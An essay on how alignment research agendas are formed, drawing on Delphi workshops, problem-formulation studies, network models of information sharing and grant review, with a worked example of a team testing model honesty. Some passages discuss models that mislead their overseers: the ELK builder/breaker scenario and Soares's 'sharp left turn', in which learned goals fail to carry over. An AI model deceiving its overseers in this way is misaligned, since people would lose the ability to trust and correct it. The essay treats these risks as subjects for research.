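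None of these studies asked which alignment research to pursue. *Expert Survey*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes closer. Its 53 specialists rated parts of a list of 105 research areas for importance and for how likely work on them was to make progress. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, they did not revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons.

### A workshop on the honesty question

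Agenda-setting meetings in AI safety often start with a draft, like the one an eight-member planning committee wrote for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A workshop on the honesty team's question could instead start with the participants' own ideas.

The plan below is for 20 participants, the upper end of the range that Rowe and Wright recommend. The group should include people who work on probes, graders and trick questions, and a few outsiders, such as a financial auditor and a psychologist who studies lying. Murphy and colleagues advise using a mixed group like this to explore uncertainty and a uniform one to find common ground.

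| Week | Participants | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer an open question alone | Send a one-page account of the problem, with no draft agenda |
| 2 | Check that the merged list still includes their idea | Merge duplicates and keep a record of every merger |
| 3 | Rate each direction and give a reason | Remove names and credentials from the reasons |
| 4 | Read all the reasons, then rate again | Hold back the histograms until everyone has answered |
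| 6 | Meet for a day to discuss the widest splits | Chair the meeting without proposing directions |
| 8 | Write minority agendas | Publish the agenda with every distribution |

The open question could be "How would you find out whether the model is honest, and what result would show that your method does not work?" It should be worded carefully. Rowe and Wright cite an American survey from 1940 in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. "Honest" can cause similar confusion, so participants should say whether they mean truthfulness or sincerity.

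Merging the answers gives the organisers more power than any other step. If they file "pay graders to look up references" under "better graders", a cheap and specific idea may be lost in a vague one. So the participants check the list before they rate anything, and anyone who objects to having their answer merged gets a separate entry for it.

Participants then give each direction two ratings from 1 to 9, one for how much the field would learn from it and one for the chance of a usable result within a year. They can also answer "don't know". Organisers hold back the histograms in week 4 because, in Rowe and Wright's experiment, people who saw reasons without averages improved the most. Rowe and Wright still recommend sending both, so organisers could choose to show the histograms too. Organisers fix the number of rounds at the start so that nobody can end the process by giving in.

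Suppose that in the final round 12 participants rate probes between 7 and 9 for how much the field would learn, and the other eight rate them between 1 and 3. The median would be at least 7, and a ranked list might put probes at the top. But the participants' reasons could show that the 12 want to know whether the model believes what it says, while the eight want to know how often its answers are false. The participants could then spend the meeting separating these two questions and looking for a test that both groups would accept, instead of arguing over whether probes deserve a 2 or an 8.

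The final document would show the full distribution of ratings for each direction in both rounds, along with how many participants dropped out and how they had last rated each direction. Any three participants could add a one-page minority agenda, in their own words and in the same format as the main one. The number three is arbitrary, but it would let a minority publish without the majority's permission while ensuring that one person's pet project does not automatically get a page. The organisers would not publish an overall ranking, because busy readers would probably look at nothing else.

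With 18 directions, the written rounds would take each participant a little over three hours, or about 65 hours for the whole group, before anyone travels to the meeting. Nobody has tested this design on alignment researchers. Anonymity would also be imperfect because the field is small, and people can often guess who wrote a reason from the method it supports. Organisers could paraphrase the reasons to hide who wrote them, but this might distort the meaning, so each author should approve the new wording.

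A funder who reads the result would learn which directions have broad support and which have a few well-informed advocates. For probes, the funder could first pay for the test both camps had accepted, then decide whether to commit a larger sum to either.

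## Studies of how teams define the problem

The participants in the imagined Delphi workshop took four weeks to discover that they had been rating probes as answers to two different questions. Structured problem formulation is meant to reveal such differences on the first day by having a group write down the problem before it compares solutions.

### What a formulation contains

Researchers usually define a problem as a gap between a present state and a desired one. A written problem statement describes both states and the obstacles between them. It also lists rival explanations of the present state, since different causes may need different remedies, and specifies a result that would show the group has succeeded.

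A group can solve a problem that it has defined wrongly. Ostrowski (2022), in *Essays on Collective Creative Problem-Solving*, gives the example of a team that plans a well in the centre of a remote village after learning that the women there walk many miles for water. But the women enjoy the walk, because it is the only time they are allowed to leave their homes. The well would solve the problem as the team defined it but leave the women worse off.

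People also tend to see the problem that their own job deals with. *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012) cites a 1958 study in which executives all read the same material about a company, and 83% of the sales executives named sales as its most important problem, compared with 29% of the others. Baer and colleagues add a political reason why people propose solutions early. Every solution implies a view of the problem, so the first person to propose one can shut out other views without arguing against them. If the honesty team starts by discussing a probe, it has already accepted that the question is what the model believes.

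### A protocol in two phases

Baer and colleagues designed a procedure called collaborative structured inquiry, which combines Maier's rule with the silent writing and turn-taking of the nominal group technique. It starts from whatever symptom someone noticed, such as the honesty team's rising scores.

In the first phase, members may talk only about symptoms. They list everything that seems connected with the first symptom, along with evidence that each item is real, and discuss each one until everyone agrees whether to include it. The honesty team might list that graders accept invented citations, that answers have become longer, and that the model says "I don't know" less often. The phase ends with a document whose wording everyone accepts.

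The second phase repeats these steps for causes, and members still may not mention solutions. A cause belongs on the list if it explains at least one symptom without predicting symptoms that the group has not found. For example, someone on the honesty team might suggest that the graders have become more lenient. In that case, they would also give answers from last month's model higher marks than they did before. The team could check this within a day by asking them to regrade a few of those answers.

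Both documents then go to people outside the group, who can add symptoms or causes if they supply evidence. Baer and colleagues require unanimity because they think a group deciding by majority will compromise before it has heard everything. They expect people to manoeuvre less over symptoms than over solutions, because nobody can yet tell from a list of symptoms whose budget will grow.

These studies judge a problem formulation by how many relevant alternatives it contains, assuming that a longer list is more likely to include the true cause. That is probably right, but the procedure does not help the group decide which cause is the true one. A research team would also have to add a step for agreeing on a test of success. Because the procedure requires unanimity, one stubborn member can keep a cause off the list, and tired members may give in just to finish.

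The parts of the procedure have some support, but there is very little for the procedure as a whole. Baer and colleagues mention early signs of success in several organisations without giving the results, and they call for proper tests. *Strategizing before strategic decision making* (Nickerson and Argyres, 2018) uses a case study to show how different formulations of one problem can lead to different decisions. This is a reason to take formulation seriously, but it is not evidence that the procedure improves how teams formulate problems.

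### Scientists planning a research centre

Ostrowski studied a task much closer to writing an alignment agenda. Twenty-eight researchers from four American universities met online to plan a bid for a multi-million-dollar engineering research centre. The organisers divided them into four teams of five to eight people and gave each team an hour to identify an important problem for society that autonomous technology could help solve.

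The four teams answered much the same three questions. Two teams began with "What do we do first?" and finished with "Where do we end up?", and the other two worked in reverse order. Ostrowski intended the first order to draw attention to what was wrong with the present, and the second to a desired future.

| Two teams combined | Began with the present | Began with the future |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking turns | 124 | 224 |
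| Average words per turn | 100 | 52 |
| Turns of more than 400 words | 9 | 1 |
| Turns containing a question | 24 | 35 |
| Members silent for at least half of the meeting | 54% | 27% |

Teams that began with the present spent a long time on each idea. Their members mostly spoke when the topic was their own, and questions often went unanswered. In one of these teams, a researcher did not know how to make people comfortable with letting a computer control their building. A colleague suggested that a third member might know, but that member started a different topic. In a team that began with the future, someone asked how far delivery drones could fly. The person speaking referred the question to a drone specialist, who gave a range of four to six kilometres.

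The teams that began with the future also wrote problem statements that better matched their members' expertise. One statement covered five research areas and the other covered four, and each area had at least one expert on the team. Of the two teams that began with the present, one ran out of time and wrote no final statement. The other team's statement covered six areas, two of which nobody on the team specialised in. Ostrowski judged that all the finished statements addressed the original concern, but the workshop's brief was so broad that it would have been hard to write one that didn't.

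Ostrowski concludes that people examine ideas closely when they think about the present and combine ideas when they think about the future. The evidence for close examination is indirect. Members rarely criticised ideas openly, so Ostrowski inferred close examination from how long they spent explaining each idea. The opening question, "What do we do first?", is also an odd way to direct attention to the present, because the answer is an action rather than a diagnosis. A team that began with "What is wrong now?" might have behaved differently.

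Both teams that began with the present had longer average turns than either of the other teams, but with two teams for each order, a few talkative people could have produced the whole pattern. If the order made no difference, a split this clean, in either direction, would still happen by chance one time in three. Ostrowski makes no claim about cause and did not measure whether better statements led to better research. The study is more useful as a description of what can happen in such a meeting than as proof that one order is better.

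A problem definition that fits members' expertise can help a team win a grant and do the work, but it can also lead the team to misjudge the problem. A team of probe specialists, for example, could decide that the honesty question is about probes because that suits its skills. Ostrowski recognises this danger and imagines electrical engineers who blame a power cut on a broken generator when somebody has only turned off a switch. An agenda workshop could start with the desired future to draw in people from different fields, then check the result against a list of present symptoms, although nobody has tested this combination.

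### Decisions that organisations kept

The largest body of evidence on how people set out to solve real problems comes from the management researcher Paul Nutt. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) reports that about half of 356 decisions in American and Canadian organisations failed. The decisions included buying equipment, launching products and reorganising departments. Nutt interviewed the people involved and followed each decision for two years, then compared four ways in which managers had begun the process.

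| How the manager began | Decisions | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 131 | 42% |
| By analysing a problem quickly | 92 | 44% |
| By setting an objective | 107 | 58% |
| By showing that performance fell short of a credible standard | 26 | 92% |

One chief executive began with a ready-made idea, a solar heat pump that another company had offered to license. The pump depended on a part called a heat wheel, and the firm spent eight years failing to find a material for it. Nobody asked whether a heat pump without the wheel would do, or how else the firm might increase its sales. By then the executive had committed to the idea, and subordinates did not want to bring bad news.

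Quick problem analysis did no better than starting with an idea. A state agency in Ohio faced a growing backlog of appeals over benefits, and its staff decided the cause was how they handled claims. They started processing similar claims in batches, but the backlog kept growing until a claim took a year. The director then discovered that a loophole in the law had let far more people apply. The staff had defined a problem before choosing a solution, as Maier's rule requires, but they had defined the wrong one. Nutt also thinks looking for problems makes people defensive, because they worry about who will get the blame.

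Managers did better when they stated the result they wanted and let others work out how to achieve it. One hospital executive, for example, set a target for cutting costs and let each department decide how to meet it. The most successful managers first showed colleagues that comparable organisations were doing better, then offered some ideas as possibilities. Managers developed several options in fewer than one in five decisions, but those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest.

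These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the managers chose their own methods. A manager with a sympathetic board and plenty of time may be more likely both to set clear objectives and to succeed. The 92% also comes from only 26 decisions, and the managers in those cases spent a lot of time winning over important colleagues.

The larger difficulty for alignment is that Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it to use, so a merger succeeded once it was complete. In Maier's terms, this measures acceptance much more than quality. Every laboratory could adopt a training method and keep it for two years even if it made no model more honest.

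### Taking conflicting aims in turn

Many problems have two conflicting aims. Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003), in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, tested how best to present such aims. They gave 120 students a story about a young lawyer whose senior partner made advances, then assigned her worse work when she refused him. She wanted to stop the harassment and stay on good terms with the firm.

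Some students saw the first aim, wrote as many solutions as they could, and then did the same for the second. Others saw both aims at once, and the rest saw neither. Students who saw the aims one at a time produced more solutions, more kinds of solutions and more solutions that served both aims. Those who saw the aims together produced fewer solutions that served one aim and ignored the other.

Part of the advantage may have come from asking students for ideas twice. The students also worked alone, and two raters judged from the written answers whether each solution would work. Still, the method is easy enough for a research team to try. The honesty team wants a model that does not say false things but also does not refuse every difficult question. Members could write ideas for the first aim, then for the second, and then cross out any that satisfy one aim by giving up the other, such as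 a model that always answers "I don't know".

### When a trial solution reveals the problem

All of this assumes that people can describe a problem before they try to solve it. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber denied this in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), at least for social problems such as crime and poverty. They argued that people can't collect all the facts first, because which facts matter depends on the solutions they have in mind. Someone who thinks jobs would end poverty will study employers, while someone who thinks education would end it will study schools.

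Experienced designers seem to work the way this argument suggests. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers to think aloud while planning a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers used partial solutions to learn about the problem and changed their account of it as they went, rather than settling the problem before solving it. Ostrowski also accepts that formulating and solving are often intertwined.

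Baer and colleagues argue for formulation by citing 33 case histories from large American companies, in which people went back and reformulated 75% of the problems they had started to solve. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign that managers had defined the problem badly or not at all. But the same argument suggests that some of those managers may have learned what the problem was only by trying to solve it, in which case a longer discussion at the start would not have helped.

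Alignment research has its own version of this method. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. One researcher acts as the "builder" and proposes a way of training the model. Another acts as the "breaker" and describes a plausible situation in which that training would produce a model that misleads people. The builder then revises the proposal, and the exchange continues.

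The researchers first proposed training a reader on cases that people can check. The reader is a separate part of the system that answers questions about what the model knows. The breaker replied that the reader might learn to say what a person would believe instead of what the model knows. Such a reader would give the same answers as the intended one on every training case where people are right. This states the problem much more exactly than "models may be dishonest", and the researchers reached it without an experiment, by proposing a solution and thinking carefully about how it could fail.

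That is a strong case for early proposals, because a ban on solutions would have delayed this discovery and might have prevented it. The benefit depends on the breaker, though, because proposing a solution doesn't help the group learn about a failure that nobody thinks of.

### Plans that miss the central difficulty

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks most alignment researchers overlook the most important failure. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) goes through about a dozen plans, mostly as imagined conversations with their supporters. He warns that he may have misrepresented some of them.

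Nate Soares calls the central difficulty the "sharp left turn". At some point, an AI system's abilities may start to carry over to many new kinds of task, while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this with how evolution shaped humans to have children, but humans went on to invent birth control. In his view, a plan that works only before this point does not address the problem that matters.

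Two of the plans address the honesty question. One would train AI systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system directed at any chosen aim, and that truth is harder to specify than most aims. The other plan would use a separate reader to follow the model's thinking. He thinks the model could develop concepts that the reader cannot follow, just when people most need to know what the model is thinking. If the reader became as capable as the model, people would have to keep the reader honest too.

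Soares fears that the field will fail because hardly anyone tries to solve the central difficulty, not because it is too hard. This seems to support formulating the problem first. If researchers had written down the sharp left turn as an obstacle, they would have noticed that their plans did not deal with it.

But his complaint also shows how a field can define its problem too early. Some of the people he imagines talking to doubt that the sharp left turn will happen, or think modest improvements in training could prevent it. If they are right, a field that had made it the official problem would have rejected useful work. Soares welcomes people who try to avoid the difficulty, as long as others attack it directly. A workshop could therefore list the sharp left turn as a disputed obstacle and ask each team to say whether its plan depends on the turn not happening.

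### Trial or commitment

Soares's conversations have almost the same form as the work of the builder and the breaker. Somebody proposes a plan, and somebody else explains how it would fail. He objects when people then carry on with the plan anyway. Those who would ban early proposals and those who would welcome them disagree largely because a proposal is useful if the group treats it as a low-effort trial that it expects to change or throw away, but harmful if people start defending it.

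The heat pump was a commitment from the start, whereas Nutt's most successful managers offered ideas as possibilities. The strongest teams in the simulated Everest expedition also suggested solutions early, but then went back to the facts. None of these studies randomly assigned groups to treat a proposal as a commitment or as a possibility, so they make it plausible that this difference matters but don't prove it.

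Steven Dow and colleagues (2010) asked novice designers to make several drafts of a web advertisement. Some received comments after every draft, while others made several drafts before they received any. Those who made several drafts first produced more varied drafts, and their final advertisements attracted more clicks and better ratings from experts. Having several drafts may make it easier to accept criticism of one of them. But an advertisement takes minutes to draft and people can count the clicks, so the result may not hold for research plans.

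The Common Lisp cleanup committee's own papers describe how it allowed proposals without letting them define the problem. Masinter's *Common Lisp Cleanup* (1988) reports that requiring a description of each problem, independent of any solution, was surprisingly helpful in avoiding unnecessary changes to the language. In *Format for proposals to the cleanup committee* (1988), the committee told authors to name each issue after the problem, not the proposal. Authors could list several labelled alternatives, but they had to say how serious it would be to do nothing and put personal opinions at the end.

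In *Issue GC-MESSAGES (Version 1)*, Pitman (1987) first explained that many systems printed messages about memory management in the middle of a program's own output, and only then proposed a remedy. According to the Common Lisp HyperSpec's *X3J13 Issues*, the X3J13 committee made several hundred decisions through write-ups of this kind.

The committee considered only complete proposals, so an author had to supply the problem and a solution at the same time. This differs from Maier's rule, although people sometimes cite the committee in support of it. The format separated the problem from the solution on the page, so a reader could accept the problem and reject the remedy. That is much harder when someone has just said "we need a probe" in a meeting. Alignment teams could copy the format with almost no extra work.

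### A one-page memo on the honesty question

Suppose the honesty team writes a memo in this format before it chooses a method. The memo calls the issue "Rising honesty scores with more than one possible cause", a name that favours no solution. The members spend an hour on the first version, then try out two solutions. For each one, somebody other than its author looks for how it would fail.

The first rule the team tries is to reward true answers instead of answers that graders like. One member checks what the rule would reward on 40 questions with known answers, 12 of which the model has answered falsely. When the member rewords those 12 as a plain quiz, the model gets four right and repeats its mistake on the other eight. The four correct answers suggest that the model knew better, although the new wording may just have been easier. The repeated mistakes look like honest errors, so about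 two-thirds of the penalties would fall on ignorance. The team realises that it wanted the model to be sincere, not always right.

The second trial, of the separate reader, takes an hour at a whiteboard. The team tries to write a training question that would distinguish a reader that reports what the model knows from one that predicts what the graders believe. They find none among the questions that graders can answer. However, they could train the reader on those questions and test it on ones that only specialists can answer and that the model has answered correctly in other settings. A reader that had only learned to predict the graders' beliefs would get many of these wrong.

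| Part of the memo | First version | After the two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Scores have risen for six weeks, and graders do not look up references | The model also gives some false answers that it corrects when someone rewords the question |
| Desired state | The model's answers are true | The model does not state what it takes to be false, and says when it does not know |
| Obstacles | The team sees R, the graders' reward, but not R*, the reward they would give without mistakes | A method that works on answers people can check may fail on the rest |
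| Rival causes | The model is more truthful, it has learned what graders like, or the graders are more lenient | It may also have learned more facts without becoming more sincere |
| Test of success | Fewer false answers on questions that the team can answer and the graders cannot | The same count, with likely errors separate from likely insincerity, and a test of any reader on harder questions than it trained on |
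| Cost of doing nothing | The team keeps training towards a score that may not measure honesty | Unchanged |

The trials took less than two days and, besides leading to these changes, gave the team a rough idea of how often truth and sincerity differ. A careful discussion might have produced some of the changes without the trials, since the distinction is not hard to see once somebody mentions it.

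The revised memo does not answer Soares's objection, because a reader that passes the test on this model could still fail on a much more capable one. The team can list it as a disputed obstacle and plan to repeat the test after each major round of training. If someone then asks for three months to build the reader, the memo already describes a result that should stop the work.

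## Models and network experiments on how much groups should share

Researchers have used mathematical models and laboratory experiments to compare groups that share everything with groups that share less, and neither kind always does better. Suppose the honesty team and three other laboratories are all thinking of building a separate reader. If the honesty team builds one, gets a poor result and posts it online, the others may drop their readers too, even if the result was a fluke. If nobody posts anything, all four may spend three months on the same mistake.

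### How bad luck spreads

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, uses a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who think the new method is probably better try it, and the rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one. Everyone then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. If they all go back to the old method, they get no more evidence about the new one, so the search ends.

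Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. The researchers all agree that an experiment on a better treatment looks favourable 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a worse one. Two of them, C and D, try the new treatment and both get unfavourable results, which has a 16% chance of happening (0.4 × 0.4).

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After hearing both results |
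|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Each unfavourable result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two-thirds (0.4 ÷ 0.6). D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. D's own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of about 56%, so without C's result D would have tried again. C's result lowers the odds to 0.86, a probability of about 46%, so D gives up and nobody tests the better treatment again.

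With the same numbers, if all four share everything, they have about a 25% chance of abandoning the better treatment within two rounds. If C and D work in isolation, the chance that both give up is about 6%, because C would have to get a bad first result and D two bad results (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if C and D stay isolated, A and B will never learn that the treatment works, so the group needs some contact to reach agreement.

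Zollman simulated larger groups in which each researcher heard either from everyone or only from two neighbours in a ring. Groups in rings found the better method more often but took much longer. In a replication by the philosopher who blogs as jweisber, ten researchers succeeded 89% of the time when they shared everything and 97% of the time in a ring. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

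### When sharing less helps

In these simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, and the difference is so small that the new method gets fewer than 500 successes in about 46% of rounds. If it worked 52.5% of the time, this would happen in only about 5% of rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other values. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. When 100 researchers shared everything, they chose correctly 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average. In a ring, they always chose correctly but needed 1,977 rounds.

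Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when the methods are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each round produces little data. Alignment teams may often be in this position, because few teams work on any one question and their tests can be small. Suppose a model gives false answers to 30% of questions after one training method and 40% after another. On a test of 50 questions, the better method would score no higher than the worse one about one time in six. On 500 questions, this would happen about once in 2,000 tests.

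The remedy in that case is a longer test rather than secrecy. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend something similar, because a community can require more data before it drops a theory, or keep some researchers working on the less promising one, without hiding results. They also cite models in which wide sharing is better. In one, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. In another, some members only want to persuade the others of their own view, as a company selling one of the methods might.

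Zollman (2025) takes a more guarded view than before in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field that finds no simple answer to whether more connections are good or bad. Variety helps mainly on difficult problems, and people may produce too little of it on their own, because whoever explores an unpromising method bears the burden while everyone benefits.

### Keeping several approaches alive

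Sharing less is only one way to keep a group from settling too early. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many methods work by producing transient diversity, which is variety that lasts long enough for the group to test different approaches before agreeing. Some methods widen the search, and others slow the spread of solutions.

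Some models treat possible solutions as points on a landscape, where height stands for quality. People climb by making small improvements, so someone may get stuck on a low hill without knowing there is a mountain elsewhere. If everyone copies the first person to reach the top of a low hill, they all get stuck there. People who start in different places, or take longer to hear about the hill, are more likely to find the mountain.

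| Device | What it does in the models | A version for alignment teams |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting ideas | Widens the search | Each team writes its own list of methods before reading the others' |
| Different ways of searching | Widens the search | One team runs experiments while another looks for proofs |
| Fewer links between groups | Slows the spread | Teams report to a few others instead of all of them |
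| Occasional contact | Slows the spread | Teams compare methods on fixed dates |
| Reluctance to switch | Slows the spread | A team changes method only for a clear improvement |

The versions of these methods for alignment teams are untested. In the models, groups found better solutions when members made errors in copying each other or were a little too attached to their own ideas, though both look like faults. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* reports a similar benefit when people copy only part of a solution, even if everyone can see everyone else's.

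Methods that keep a group's views diverse for longer also slow agreement. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), Wu and O'Connor point out that these methods do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that is already successful. Smaldino and colleagues note that the benefits of these methods may not add up when they are combined. A group whose members are already stubborn may do better with more contact, because its members need a lot of evidence before they change their minds.

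They also list assumptions that often fail in alignment research. The models assume that people can compare solutions directly, agree on which is better and want the same outcome. Two alignment teams may disagree about whether one method has beaten another. Unless they agree on a test, continuing to work on both methods would preserve variety without leading to a decision.

### Experiments on contact and copying

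In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 attempts. Some saw the other two members' routes after every attempt, some after every third attempt, and others never.

| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes the group tried | Success when people could reload their best route |
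|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact. They did not find it significantly more often than people working alone, but their average route was shorter. Even the person with the best route in the group improved most after seeing the others' routes, probably because worse routes sometimes contained good stretches that the best one lacked.

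The advantage disappeared when people could reload their own best route with a click, because they then explored less. Saved code could have the same effect on a research team. If every new attempt begins with last month's working probe, researchers working apart may produce only more versions of that probe.

An earlier experiment measured the search for facts separately from the search for explanations. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) arranged people in networks of 16 and varied the clustering, which is high when a person's contacts also talk to one another. Boston University's *Collaboration Has Its Limits* reports that people in less clustered networks produced 17.5% more unique theories or solutions, while people in highly clustered ones were 5% more efficient at finding unique facts. The count of theories doesn't measure their quality, but the two results suggest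 that a group may need to be connected differently when collecting evidence than when explaining it.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the experiment closest to research work, in which data scientists competed on difficult statistical modelling problems. In all 16 competitions, groups whose networks passed on information less efficiently did better, both on average and in their best solution. Participants always had a clear score for comparing solutions, and they adopted only those that scored better than their own. Alignment teams often lack such a score.

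Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks*. They ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16 and expected, based on earlier work, that slower networks might do better on problems that needed a long search. Instead, the best-connected groups did better even on complex problems. Smaldino and colleagues explain that people in those groups kept trying different things even though they could see everyone else's answers. Simulated researchers usually copy the best answer they can see, but real people may see it and still search elsewhere.

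### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the problems studied. If a problem has one good solution and every small improvement leads towards it, somebody will find it quickly and the group only has to share it. Smaldino and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which fully connected groups did best on a problem of this kind, but less connected groups did better when there were several tempting, inferior solutions. In another experiment, players mixed ingredients into medicines, and good mixtures became ingredients for later ones. More than half of the partly connected groups got past the limits set by their early discoveries, but none of the fully connected groups did.

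Whom people copy also matters. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both kinds of result in simulations. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members follow the most common solution, and less connected groups do better when members copy the most successful one. Following the most common solution is slower because several people must adopt it first, which gives the others time to find something better.

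The most recent explanation is that the best network depends on whether people copy answers or ask for help. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 people with different skills searching a landscape with many hills. A person who copied moved to the best position that a contact had found. A person who collaborated stayed put and asked contacts what steps they could see from there. Groups that mostly copied did best in a line, where each person had at most two contacts, while groups that mostly collaborated did best when everyone was in contact. Copying raised the average quality of solutions but made the best solution worse than what people found alone. Fully connected groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

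Zollman's review illustrates why a conclusion is less useful than the evidence behind it. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first person draws two red and one blue and says "red". The next three each draw two blue and one red, but they also say "red" because the first announcement outweighs or balances what they drew. If they had all shown one another their marbles, they would have counted seven blue and five red. Similarly, four laboratories that each announce "probes look promising" may have less evidence between them than it seems.

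Groups of AI agents show similarly mixed results. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), fully connected and hierarchical groups gained the most accuracy, while sparser ones improved more gradually. Agreement helped or hurt depending on whose answers spread. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested temporary dissent on two older models. Dissent helped one model as the theory predicts, but helped the other only when it changed the model's reasoning and not just its answers.

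### Three teams with twelve weeks

Suppose the honesty team and two others have twelve weeks to find a way to tell whether a model is honest. They would lose too much by working in secret, but they don't have to share everything at the same time.

| What a team has | When it tells the others | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs, test questions and facts about the model | At once | The others can use them whatever method they have chosen |
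| Results of its own method | At once, with the number of trials | Nobody drops a method until it has had the amount of testing they agreed on at the start |
| Complete designs and working code | In weeks 4 and 8 | Each team explores before it can copy |
| Evidence that a model already in use is dangerous | At once, and to its developer | Delay could hurt people |

The second row is the main protection against the run of bad luck Zollman describes. C's result did harm only because D stopped testing after hearing it. If the four researchers had agreed to run ten experiments before giving up, D could have read C's result and kept testing.

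In week 4, a team could borrow one part of another's method, such as its trick questions, and keep the rest of its own. By week 8, the teams would choose one or two methods and work on them together. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that teams with fewer interactions were better at innovating and teams with more were better at refining their work, though the effects were modest. Weeks 4 and 8 are guesses, since none of these experiments lasted for weeks or involved alignment researchers. If the teams had only three weeks in total, they should probably share everything from the start and accept a narrower search.

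Working apart also means that two teams will sometimes test the same thing. Suppose a method has an even chance of working, a trial takes a team two weeks, and a method that works would save the field 30 weeks. If a working method still fails a trial 40% of the time, one trial has a 40% chance of missing it, and two independent trials have a 16% chance. The second trial is therefore worth

0.5 × (0.40 − 0.16) × 30 = 3.6 weeks

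which is more than the two it takes. A third would be worth about 1.4 weeks, so it would be a waste. This leaves out the time that teams lose when a useless method passes a trial. It also assumes that the trials fail for unrelated reasons. Two teams that use the same graders would probably miss the same invented citations, so the second team should write its own test.

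## Studies of how grant panels choose, and what alignment funders could change

Two teams can test a method independently only if someone funds both. A funder can narrow a field at four points before any research begins. First, a call for proposals that names a method will mostly attract people who already use it. Second, reviewers score a proposal according to what they know, so different reviewers may reach a different result. Third, when reviewers discuss a proposal, one person's doubts can spread to the rest. Fourth, the rule for combining their scores can eliminate a proposal that one reviewer thinks is the best of the year.

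Most of the evidence comes from medical research, where researchers have been able to run experiments inside real grant competitions.

### What the calls ask for

Calls for alignment research differ in how much of the answer they supply. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, the large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave applicants a list of research areas with suggested projects and then asked for an expression of interest. The grants directory Granted AI counts 21 areas, including model transparency, adversarial machine learning and the psychology of language models. These three are more fields of work than problems. An applicant with a new kind of probe would know where to apply, but one who wanted to borrow a method from financial auditing would have to find an area that could accommodate it.

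UK AISI's Alignment Project instead posed the two broad problems described earlier. AISI broke them down into questions for each discipline, and also invited projects that fitted none of the questions. It warned applicants not to read anything into the extra detail on some topics, which mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. But a detailed question is easier to answer than a vague one, so that earlier work may have shaped the applications anyway. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for a "problem statement" of up to 500 words, in which applicants could also explain how they would solve the problem and what would be new about their work.

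Other calls are even broader. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, offered grants that could reach $5 million or more for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to distribute $20–40 million in its 2026 rounds, has tracks based on values. One is about how to support uses of AI that strengthen freedom, and another is about how AI could empower the disempowered.

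Suggested projects probably narrow the range of proposals, but they also help newcomers, who may not apply if they can't tell what a funder wants. A funder could measure the effect by sending two versions of a call to similar groups of researchers, one with suggested projects and one without, and counting the different methods each group proposes.

### Reviewers and unfamiliar ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how reviewers treat novel proposals in a competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 short proposals to score on a ten-point scale. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

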